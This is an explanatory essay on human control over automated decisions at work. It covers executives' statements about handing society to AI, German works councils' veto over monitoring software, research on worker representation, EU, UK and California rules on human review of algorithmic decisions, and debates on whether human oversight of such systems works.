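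Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that people should have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it. Elon Musk has long predicted that people will become something like pet Labradors to a superintelligent AI, but he has also supported technology to enhance the human brain so that people keep an advantage.

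Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, a clear statement of the view that control has value apart from its results.

Amodei replied on the day the article appeared. The Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, which people can reject even if an autocrat would decide faster.

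He also distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he thinks more autonomy in such tasks is often desirable and will save many lives. But he would accept limits on some uses, to give people time to adapt to job losses and to stop AI from building more powerful AI with too little supervision.

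Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei about the slogans. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks on the topic.

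The leaders' stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. Altman called gradually handing over society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same words about handing governance to AI. Their companies also both sell systems that do more and more work without people. The harder cases are tasks that also give the software power over someone. For example, drawing up a rota is a task in Amodei's sense, but the program that does it also determines when a sales assistant can see their children.

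## Do consultation and veto rights slow firms down?

If the chain of shops were in Germany and its staff had a works council, management could not introduce the scheduling program until the council agreed or an arbitration body settled the matter. Employers complain that such waits hold back new technology, while unions argue that systems work better when staff have agreed to them. A delay can still leave a firm better off, depending on how long it lasts and what the firm gains from it.

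### What a works council can stop

The most important of these rights is in Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, the German law on works councils. It gives councils codetermination over technical systems intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, according to *German Government Reform Package* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of planned reforms.

German courts read "intended" to cover any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer plans to do with it. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a guide from a textile employers' association, warns that a theoretical possibility of monitoring is enough. The rule therefore covers a scheduling program that records who clocked in late, even if no manager looks at the records. It also covers much ordinary office software, which logs who did what and when.

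Südwesttextil cites a Hamburg labour court decision that found no right to codetermination where employees used ChatGPT through private accounts. The employer had no access to the data those accounts produced, so it couldn't use that data to monitor employees. The result could be different for company accounts.

Other decisions about the same program come under different rights.

| Decision | Council's right | If the two sides disagree |
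|---|---|---|
| Planning to use AI | Information and consultation | The employer decides |
| Introducing software that could monitor staff | Codetermination | An arbitration body decides |
| Setting the times of shifts | Codetermination | An arbitration body decides |
| Closing a shop, if this counts as a major restructuring | Negotiation | The employer decides, but arbitration can set compensation |

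The council thus has much more power over how the firm uses a program than over what the firm does as a business. A paper before the Bundestag, the German parliament, criticizes this and describes works councils that had planned a cheaper production line to secure their site, only for management to be legally free to ignore the plans.

### How the arbitration works

If the talks fail, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they agree on a neutral chair or ask a labour court to choose one. The members first vote without the chair. If there is no majority, they discuss the matter again and the chair votes too. The committee's ruling takes the place of an agreement between the two sides.

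This makes the council's veto temporary, since the committee can rule for the employer. The committee can also impose a compromise, such as allowing the scheduling program but forbidding managers to use its records in disciplinary cases. Until there is an agreement or a ruling, the employer may not switch the program on, and the council can ask a court to stop an employer that does.

The law sets no deadline for the talks or the ruling, although the committee must start work without delay. But a court that has to appoint the chair should deliver its decision within two weeks and must do so within four, and the losing side then has two weeks to appeal. Either side also has two weeks to challenge a ruling for exceeding the committee's discretion. A dispute can therefore end within weeks or last many months, depending mostly on how quickly the people involved can meet and agree.

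### How much time firms lose

Employers have complained about these procedures for years. Deutscher Juristentag (2026), an association of lawyers that debates changes to the law, lists lengthy arbitration and the councils' extensive rights over digital technology among employers' main criticisms. Orrick reports that codetermination often creates a lot of administrative work and can delay digital projects. In September 2026 the employers' confederation BDA complained that codetermination slows down the introduction of new work equipment "in a dangerous way", according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber*.

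Neither Orrick nor the newspaper's account of the BDA's demands gives a typical length for these delays. Even a reliable average would be hard to interpret, because a firm without a council also needs time to introduce a program. Suppose preparing the data takes four months and talks with the council take five. The council adds one month if both start on the same day, but five if management opens the talks only when the data are ready.

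Data problems take up a lot of firms' attention. In a Weizenbaum Institute survey of 440 German companies, reported in Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (2026), managers described data protection and data quality as their greatest difficulties with AI. This suggests that many projects would have taken a while even without negotiations with works councils. But the finding doesn't show how long those negotiations took, and some of the arguments about data protection may have been with the council. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide for employers, advises them to check early whether they have to involve the council.

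Updates are a harder problem because they keep coming. In 2021 BVAU, an association of companies' employment lawyers, asked parliament to clarify Section 87 because firms receive so many programs, updates and upgrades. Suppose a firm uses 40 programs and each gets four updates a year. Discussing every update with the council for two hours would take 320 hours a year. Selective review can be applied to these negotiations as well as to single decisions. If the two sides agreed to discuss only updates that added a way to monitor staff, and one in ten did, the talks would take 32 hours a year, plus the time needed to sort the updates.

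Most German firms have no works council to consult about new software. A study by the employer-friendly institute IW, cited in Ostfriesen-Zeitung, found councils in only 7% of establishments. Those establishments are mostly large, so councils still represent about a third of private-sector employees, down from half in 1996. Codetermination can delay software at some of the country's biggest employers, but it can't explain slow progress at the 93% of establishments without a council.

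### What an early agreement might save

Unions reply that firms lose more when they introduce software badly. A model agreement on AI from the Gemeinsame Arbeitsstelle RUB/IGM, a joint office of Ruhr University Bochum and the metalworkers' union IG Metall, argues that firms introduce AI more successfully, and with fewer legal problems, if they involve the council early. Yasmin Fahimi, head of the German trade union confederation (DGB), says in its *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) that the way firms introduce AI is often still problematic. Fraunhofer IAO's *Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026), a joint paper of ten principles by the services union ver.di and a research institute, also connects employee involvement with innovation.

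According to heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, Krzywdzinski thinks that consultation may occasionally slow down the introduction of a system, but that the time is well spent.

Whether they do depends on how often consultation prevents a failure. Let *g* be what a program is worth to the firm each month, *d* the months of delay, *F* the loss from a failed introduction, and *Δ* the amount by which consultation lowers the chance of failure. If the firm counts only its own money, consultation pays when

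*Δ* × *F* > *d* × *g*

In an invented example, the scheduling program is worth €10,000 a month and a failed introduction would cost €200,000. A three-month delay costs €30,000, so the talks must lower the chance of failure by more than 15 percentage points to justify it. If they take only two weeks, the break-even point is about 2.5 points. The unions' argument is therefore much more convincing for short talks than for long ones. A fuller calculation would also include what the staff gain or lose.

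In the Weizenbaum survey, 40 companies had given up an AI application in IT after a pilot, 21 in human resources and 15 in procurement. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack think these companies had expected too much and didn't see the benefits they hoped for. Consultation might have exposed some of these hopes sooner, since staff often know why a task is harder than it looks. But every company in the survey had a works council, so having one doesn't guarantee that a project will succeed, and we can't tell from the figures whether companies without one fail more often.

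### An experiment in three factories

The OECD paper *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) directly tested whether consultation can improve a system for both firms and workers. In three German manufacturing firms, workers took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulated algorithmic management system. The researchers could alter the simulation in ways that affected both the firm's productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs.

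Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how the system should work. They agreed on a design that, in their judgement, kept the productivity gains and made the jobs better. Freeman and Lazear's model of works councils predicts this kind of improvement when each side knows something the other doesn't.

However, the people who judged that productivity would hold up had negotiated the design themselves, so they had some reason to think well of it. A firm would want to know whether output stayed the same after several months, when workers had got used to the system and managers were under pressure to meet their targets. Three firms from one sector are also a small sample, and firms that let researchers run such an experiment probably have better relations with their staff than most. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other sectors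 and countries. It shows that an agreement good for both sides is possible, but not how often real talks produce one or how long they take.

It also matters whom a firm consults. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement from the committee that represents unions at the OECD, discusses a survey in which 63% of firms said they consulted workers about algorithmic management, though most of this consultation was with managers. A firm that asks only its shop managers about the scheduling program may never hear about the assistant's late close and early start.

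### Why councils with the same rights have different influence

A legal right doesn't guarantee a council much influence. In the Weizenbaum survey, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack also interviewed members of 233 works councils.

| Stage of a new technology | Councils involved | Companies that involved employees themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Planning it | 35% | 32% |
| Introducing it | 53% | 49% |
| Monitoring its use | 44% | 41% |

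Councils were least involved in planning, although many important design choices happen then. About half the councils described a cooperative relationship with management, while the other half reported a lack of involvement and had to fight repeatedly even for their legal rights. In these firms, the two sides typically argued about how long a pilot should last, whether to bring in outside experts, and how to handle performance monitoring and data.

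Some of the delay that firms blame on codetermination may come from management's decision to involve the council late. But managers may also involve a council late because it has held up earlier projects. The survey can't separate these explanations.

Councils also differ in how well they understand the technology. Among those at companies that used AI, 37% agreed in 2025 that management had given them enough information to understand it, up from 25% a year earlier. The share with sufficient training opportunities rose from 42% to 57%. But about half of all councils had still done nothing to build their knowledge of AI. Since 2021 the law has made it easier for councils to bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense, but only 17% had used this option. Perhaps because the employer has to pay, the two sides increasingly disagree about which programs count as AI, with 28% of councils reporting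 this dispute, up from 22% the year before.

A council that doesn't understand a program can approve it even though it would harm staff, or delay it unnecessarily while trying to find out more. Paying for an expert could therefore protect staff and shorten the delay.

*Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions*, published in *Work and Occupations* in January 2026, compares how works councils at three German information and communications companies tried to influence the adoption and use of AI tools, and investigates the conditions that help workers gain a voice. All three councils worked under the same national law, so the law alone can't explain any differences in their influence. Three cases from a single industry are useful for tracing how a council gains influence, but too few to measure how much each condition matters.

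Firms and councils seem to be getting more practice. In the 2024 survey, 4 companies had an agreement specifically about AI, compared with 31 in 2025. Some of the increase could be because different companies took part, but among the 160 that answered in both years, the number rose from 2 to 12. The first agreement probably takes the longest, because the two sides must settle general questions such as who may see the data. Later programs can reuse the answers.

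### What happened when workers gained representation

None of this shows how worker representation affects a firm's results. Simple comparisons can be misleading. *Who Benefits from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) found that workers in Norway were better paid in firms with employee representatives on the board. But these firms also tended to be larger and more unionised, and once size and unionisation were taken into account, representation itself made little or no difference to pay.

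Changes in the law allow a better comparison. In 1991 Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on the board or in another management body. In *Voice at Work* (2025), Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared how these firms changed after the law with how smaller firms changed over the same period. If productivity had risen by 6% in the larger firms and 5% in the smaller ones, for example, this method would attribute the extra percentage point to the law. The method works if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the law.

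The law slightly raised productivity, firms' chances of survival and the amount of capital per worker. Workers were no less likely to quit, and their pay, health, job security and satisfaction improved a little at most. A later reform that gave workers representation on the shop floor had similarly small effects. Interviews and surveys suggested that representatives helped workers and employers share information but did not give workers much more power.

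Owners may invest less if they expect workers to use their influence to capture part of the return, a problem economists call hold-up. Until 1994, German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. A reform then removed this duty for many newly founded corporations but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) tests for hold-up by comparing firms founded shortly before and after the change.

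| | Finland, right to representation from 1991 | Germany, a third of supervisory board seats |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Slightly more capital per worker | More capital |
| Firm's performance | Slightly higher productivity and survival | No clear effect on profitability |
| Workers | No fewer resignations, small gains in job quality at most | No larger share of the firm's gains in pay |

Firms with worker representatives had more capital, possibly because regular contact made it easier for the two sides to agree on investment. If hold-up were a serious problem at this level of worker influence, these firms should have had less.

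Jäger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their review of codetermination in general. Most reliable studies of individual firms find effects close to zero or slightly positive, and they don't rule out moderate gains in productivity, wages and job stability. The reviewers suggest two reasons for the small effects, besides the limited authority that the laws give workers. Countries with such laws already had a lot of informal contact between managers and workers, and unions and collective agreements may already have been serving much of the same purpose.

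These results count against the strongest claims on both sides, that worker representation ruins firms or that it transforms jobs. They are much weaker evidence about a veto over software, because a minority of board members can lose every vote and a representative whose main job is to pass on information can't stop a program. Section 87 gives a works council considerably more power over a monitoring system than the Finnish law gave anyone.

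The losses from delay could also be real but too small for these studies to detect. If a program would raise productivity by 2% and the talks delay it by three months, the firm loses 0.5% of one year's output. That may be a lot of money for a large company, but it would be hard to distinguish from chance variation in studies of overall productivity.

In *The Dynamic Effects of Works Councils on Labour Productivity*, Mueller and Stegmaier (2017) followed West German establishments over time and found that productivity was lower than expected in the first five years after workers set up a works council, and then rose steadily. One interpretation is that managers and councillors need several years to learn to work together, which would fit the Weizenbaum survey's finding of conflict in some firms and cooperation in others. But workers often elect a council in response to something, such as a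 reorganisation or trouble in the firm, that could itself lower productivity. This makes the evidence weaker than evidence from a change in the law that applies to only some firms.

### Do firms with councils use less AI?

Gasparro and Wiemann (2026), in *Nutzung und Verwendung von KI*, found that establishments with a works council in the German state of Baden-Württemberg use AI more often than those without one. If vetoes seriously held back technology, one might expect them to use it less. Exporters also use AI more often than firms that sell only in Germany.

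Firm size could produce a correlation like this one even if councils had no effect. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben*, report that large establishments are among the most likely to use generative AI, and they are also the most likely to have a council. To use invented figures, suppose that 60% of large establishments and 20% of small ones use AI, and that councils make no difference. Establishments with councils would still use AI more often overall, because more of them are large.

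| | Establishments | Use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Large, with a council | 80 | 48 |
| Large, without a council | 20 | 12 |
| Small, with a council | 45 | 9 |
| Small, without a council | 855 | 171 |

In total, 46% of establishments with a council use AI, compared with 21% of those without one. Councils seem to more than double AI use, although they have no effect in the example. Comparing only firms of similar size would remove this distortion, but other distortions could remain. For instance, well-run firms may both adopt technology early and get on with their councils.

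The correlation is still evidence against the claim that councils generally keep AI out. If they did, firms with councils would need some other advantage large enough to hide the effect. The correlation is less useful for judging delay, because a firm that adopted AI six months late still counts as a user.

*Mitbestimmter Fortschritt nützt allen* (Böckler Impuls, 2025), published by the German unions' research foundation, summarises work on industrial robots by Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker. Among plants that automated, those with a works council had a lower risk of layoffs, provided more training and had faster productivity growth. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that councils protect jobs only at the firm's expense. But the results don't show whether councils delayed the purchase of the robots, and welding robots raise fewer questions about monitoring than software that scores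 phone calls.

*Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?* (Pusch, Kudic and Agyepong, 2026) reports on another survey, which asked works councils about AI's effects on work. Many councils said workloads fell after AI was introduced, whereas other digital technologies had more often increased them. After two years, the number of jobs had risen slightly overall. Bettina Kohlrausch, who heads the institute behind the survey, said that codetermination seemed to be an important factor but called the results a snapshot (Böckler Impuls, 2026). The survey covered workplaces with councils, so it can't show whether workplaces without them did worse.

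Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey has the same limitation. Its 2024 wave found that employees accepted AI more readily in firms that involved the council, but firms with good relations may have had both more involvement and more trust to begin with. According to heise online, employees also complained less about work becoming more intense where management had involved the council from the outset. Both findings come from interviews with managers and councillors, not the wider workforce.

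Better evidence may be coming. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* describes a project on how German works councils affect firms' adoption and use of AI, and notes that worker voice in this area is still largely unstudied.

### What Germany may change

On 2 July 2026 the German government presented a package of 34 reforms. According to Orrick, one would make it faster and easier to introduce software, updates and AI systems without fundamentally questioning codetermination. The government wanted employers' associations and unions to work out concrete proposals first. In December, *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reported that the union confederation DGB and the employers' confederation BDA had agreed on a joint position on the economic opportunities of AI, but not on the role of codetermination.

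The BDA wants deadlines for works councils' involvement and for agreements. In especially urgent cases, employers could act for the time being without waiting for the council or the conciliation committee. If the employer and the council had not agreed on a restructuring, such as a plant closure, by the deadline, the employer would decide alone and the council could check the decision afterwards. The BDA's president, Rainer Dulger, argues that jobs are also at risk when firms lose orders and digital projects take too long.

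IG Metall rejected the proposals the next day. Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026) reports the union's view that councils protect employees' health and rights, and that the law should strengthen them. Deutscher Juristentag lists union demands for wider rights over data protection and a say in decisions that a parent company takes abroad. The Bundesrat (2025), the chamber that represents the German states, also called for stronger, updated rights. It stated that codetermination demonstrably improves the quality of business decisions, a much stronger claim than the research supports.

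Germany has tried a deadline before. BDA's *Stellungnahme zum Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Betriebsratswahlen und der Betriebsratsarbeit* (2021) points to a rule in force from 1996 to 1998 that allowed three months at most, including arbitration. But that rule covered restructurings, where the employer has the final decision anyway. Applying it to monitoring software would take more away from the council, because the law now requires the council's consent or a ruling in its place.

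The effect of a deadline depends on what happens when it passes. Suppose the council objects to the scheduling program's records of lateness because managers could use them in appraisals. At present, the employer can't use the program until the dispute is over, so the council can gain concessions by taking its time. If the employer could go ahead after three months without an agreement, management could simply wait. A deadline for the committee's ruling would limit the delay without letting either side decide the outcome, although the committee would need enough time to understand the program.

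Provisional use can also do lasting harm to employees. An assistant who missed a promotion because of a program's records may not get another chance, even if the employer later loses the right to use the program and switches it off. The risk is smaller if the program runs at first without storing data about individuals, and firms and councils can already agree on a trial of this kind.

Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, argues that works councils do their best to reduce the risks of AI but will need standards that apply beyond a single company. Such standards might also save time. If 1,000 firms buy the same scheduling program and each spends 100 hours negotiating about it, they spend 100,000 hours in total, much of it on the same questions. An industry-wide standard could settle what the program may record and leave each council to discuss what differs between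 firms, such as which shops close late.

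## How much human involvement does the law require, and at what cost?

A works council's veto protects staff as a group, but only where a council exists. Most laws on automated decisions instead give rights to individuals or require the organisation to appoint someone to oversee the system. The European Union has three such laws, which apply to different organisations and at different stages.

### What three EU laws require

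The oldest of these requirements is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

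Article 22 might not help the sales assistant with the late close and early start. The software isn't deciding alone if the shop manager really decides the rota, and a single bad shift may not be significant enough for the article to apply. A right to ask for a person is also of little use to people who don't know about the decision, like some of those accused of fraud by Michigan's software.

The EU's AI Act applies earlier, when the system is designed. Under Article 14, developers of high-risk systems must build them so that people can understand their limits, reject or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires an employer that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell workers and their representatives before putting it into use.

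The high-risk category includes software used to hire, promote, dismiss or evaluate people, or to assign tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. A scheduling program that gave the busiest shifts to the fastest assistants would probably count, but one that used only sales forecasts and availability might not. The Act doesn't generally require a human in the loop, so an overseer who watches and can step in may be enough. EU lawmakers have postponed the duties for workplace systems to 2 December 2027.

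The Platform Work Directive is stricter but covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Its reviewers must have the power to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports a deadline of 2 December 2026 for writing these rules into national law.

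| | Before the system is used | The single decision | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | | No significant decision by software alone, with exceptions | Human intervention on request |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Developer makes oversight possible; employer informs workers | A competent person oversees the system and can step in | Employer keeps monitoring the system |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform informs and consults workers' representatives | A person decides on suspensions and dismissals | Review within two weeks; evaluation of the system every two years |

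Aloisi and De Stefano point out that these laws leave gaps. The rules for platforms don't cover shops, and some management software falls outside the AI Act's definition of AI. A delivery rider therefore has a clearer right to a human decision than a sales assistant does.

### What the Quality Jobs Act might add

The European Commission intends to fill some of these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act. As of 9 December 2026 it had not proposed the law, though the proposal was due on 15 December. Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) reports that a leaked draft would ban algorithms from firing workers and let unions request reviews of flawed systems, with compensation for harm.

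Stanciuc (2026), in *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work*, describes other leaked provisions. Employers could not use AI to assess workers' cognitive abilities from brain data, although some versions make exceptions for safety, such as detecting fatigue. National governments would have to keep algorithmic management proportionate and consult unions and employers' groups. The Commission can still change the text before it adopts a proposal, and the European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it.

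Individual appeals in Michigan left the faulty rules in place. A review requested by a union could examine the whole system and find such a rule after only a few complaints. Aloisi and De Stefano also want employers to be required to suspend harmful systems and to remain responsible for software they buy.

Another proposal, the Commission's planned changes to the GDPR, could make such faults harder to find. The changes would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU, according to a European Trade Union Institute study reported in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). Uber drivers have used their existing right to see their data to defend themselves, including in court.

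### How courts recognise a rubber stamp

Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Without these conditions, a company could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve".

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in April 2023, in cases drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud. The company argued that its software only flagged suspicious activity and that specialists on its risk team made the decisions. A lower court had accepted that argument in 2021.

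The appeal court concluded that the human involvement in Uber's decisions was "not much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber hadn't shown what its employees had contributed to the decisions or what qualifications they had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers first. The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding an explanation from the drivers. In the Ola case, the court required the company to explain its automated fraud scores and earnings profiles.

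The two courts disagreed about how much proof a company has to give. Under the appeal court's approach, a company needs records that show what its reviewers looked at and why they agreed with the software. Naming a review team isn't enough. Suppose a system flags 300 accounts a day, and two reviewers have six hours each to check them. They have 2.4 minutes per account, which is hardly enough to phone a driver, and a log of review times would make that obvious.

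The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in December 2023. It ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a credit score that lenders draw on strongly. Article 22 still covers the score if a lender's employee reviews it but nearly always follows it. The same reasoning could apply to a supplier that scores job applicants, if employers reject almost everyone with a low score.

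These rulings depend on whether the person had a real part in the decision, not on whether the decision was right. A conscientious reviewer can talk to a driver, study the evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Parliament loosened the UK version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now let software alone make most decisions that significantly affect people. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a decision that a person merely rubber-stamps counts as solely automated in Britain too.

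Review on request is a kind of selective review in which the people affected choose the cases. They often have information that the software lacks. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. Half of the people who got a wrong decision ask for a review, as do 45 of the other 950. Reviewers then see only 70 cases, of which 25, or 36%, are wrong, compared with 5% in a random sample.

But the other 25 errors go uncorrected. How many errors remain depends on whether people understand the decision and feel safe challenging it. A customer refused a loan has little to fear from complaining, while a sales assistant on probation may keep quiet. So the British approach will probably work better for customers than for employees, unless employers add random checks.

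### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

A software developer in California missed three weeks of work without pay because an employer's system terminated them by mistake and locked them out of the office and their workstation without anyone stepping in. State senator Jerry McNerney cited the case in support of a law on such decisions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026). It took two attempts to pass such a law.

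The first bill, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), required employers to give workers 30 days' written notice before first using software for decisions about pay, schedules, discipline and other conditions of work. Employers also had to keep a list of these systems and tell job applicants if software would help choose among them. Employers could not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone. If they relied on it primarily, a human reviewer had to examine its output and any other relevant information.

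The bill did not require the reviewer to reach an independent conclusion. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, an employment law firm's guide, noted that nothing in the bill required the reviewer to overturn the software's decision or stopped employers from relying primarily on the software. Legislators had already removed stronger rights from the bill, including workers' rights to appeal, to correct errors in their data and to sue, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7*.

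Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. HR Dive quotes his objection to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He thought the restrictions were too broad, might take away a useful way to reward high performers, and didn't directly address misuse. He also expected regulations from the state's privacy agency to address some of the same issues.

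Newsom had a point about how broad the bill was. It exempted spam filters and calculators, but an ordinary scheduling program would have needed a notice. But the notice would have cost little, and it was the only part of the bill that reached current staff before a system affected them. Workers who know about a program in advance can raise a problem with its rules before anyone gets a bad shift or a warning.

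McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 947, which required notice only after a decision. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that by June the bill again let workers sue and required an independent investigation before a dismissal. Legislators removed both provisions before Newsom signed the bill on 30 September. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027.

| | SB 7, July 2025 | SB 7 as vetoed | SB 947, June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
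|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to workers before use | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Human review before discipline or dismissal | Reviewer's own investigation | Reviewer examines output and other information | Independent investigation | A person corroborates the decision |
| Appeal to a different reviewer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Workers can sue | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A weakness of the final law, as worded in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), is that it lets the person corroborate the decision with the data that produced the software's output, as well as with other evidence such as personnel files or interviews. A warehouse supervisor could confirm a low productivity score by looking at the scanner records behind it. If the scanner was broken, the records and the score would both be wrong. A doctor has the same problem when treating an AI system's opinion as independent even though it rests on the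 same evidence as the doctor's own.

Other parts are stronger. If the person finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or can't corroborate it, the employer may not use it for the decision. If someone shows in a legal case that the employer used such a system, the employer, which has the records, must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Unions can agree to waive the law in a collective agreement that includes protection from algorithmic management.

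The law also bans decisions by software alone, but it is unclear how many employers that affects. The union federation behind the bill cited a ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers. A fifth of those, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. ResumeBuilder is a commercial website, so its survey may not represent managers in general. For most employers, the duty to corroborate probably matters more.

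### Can people do what these laws ask?

All these laws assume that a suitable person can catch a system's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that this assumption is usually wrong. People often defer to bad recommendations and override good ones.

Green's second argument is that oversight rules can do harm even when the overseer makes no difference. The rules reassure officials and the public, so governments adopt algorithms they would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the employee who signed the decision rather than on those who chose the system.

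Suppose a government will accept a system that gets at most 10% of cases wrong. A supplier offers one that gets 20% wrong and promises that reviewers will catch 60% of the errors. That would leave 8% wrong, so the government accepts the system. If the reviewers catch only 10% of the errors, 18% of decisions are wrong. Without the promise of human review, the government would have rejected the system and nobody would have suffered those errors.

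Green would still give people a role. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that there is evidence its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the plan. This would move much of people's say from individual cases to the choice of system.

The usual reply is that reviewers fail because organisations put them in a position where they are likely to fail. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job and suitable intentions. The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive similarly require competence, training and authority.

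The evidence supports some parts of this reply better than others. Authority clearly matters, since Michigan's staff couldn't do much good while they had to follow the same rules as the software. Time seems to matter too, since Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of experiments found that people monitor automation less carefully when they have several tasks at once. But the review also found that experts are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and that neither training nor instructions prevented it.

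Giving reviewers more time for each case also makes the wait for a review longer. If a reviewer who is busy 40% of the time starts spending twice as long on each case, the average wait becomes 12 times as long. An organisation that wants thorough reviews must therefore hire more people or review fewer cases.

Green's argument is strongest when the system's basic rule is at fault. More time and training for the staff who handled Robodebt cases would not have made income averaging lawful. The reply is stronger when a capable person has different information, as with Senegal's tax inspectors. The two positions are compatible in practice, because the law could require organisations to test their reviewers on cases with known answers before their involvement counts as a safeguard. A small employer with three dismissals a year couldn't run such a test, but a supplier that sells the same software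 to thousands of employers could.

### What officials expect it to cost

The most direct official estimate comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which valued the time users would spend on human oversight at about €5,000 to €8,000 a year, depending on how they use the system. Suppliers would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system comply, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Commission assumed such a system would cost about €170,000.

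The estimate for oversight fits a single shop. If the manager spends three hours and twenty minutes a week checking the rota, at €30 an hour, the checking costs about €5,200 a year. But a chain that runs the same program in 50 shops would pay €260,000 a year if every manager did this. Oversight costs depend mainly on how many decisions people check and how long they spend checking them, so a yearly average for all users gives an employer little guidance.

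The Commission's main estimate for the Platform Work Directive, up to €4.5 billion a year in extra costs for platforms, is even less useful here because those costs come from treating more people as employees, not from reviewing automated decisions.

California's estimates cover costs to the state, not to private employers. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025) examined the July 2025 version of the bill, which still included appeals. It calculated that ten state bodies would pay a total of $3 million a year if each hired two people at $150,000 per person. This was only an illustration, because nobody knew how many state bodies used such systems.

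The committee also reported that the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment law, expected to need at least $603,000 in the first year and $570,000 a year after that. The office warned that it would need more money if it received more than a few dozen complaints a year. At 36 complaints a year, $570,000 comes to almost $16,000 per complaint. The committee thought a few dozen was probably too low, because California has nearly 17 million wage and salary earners.

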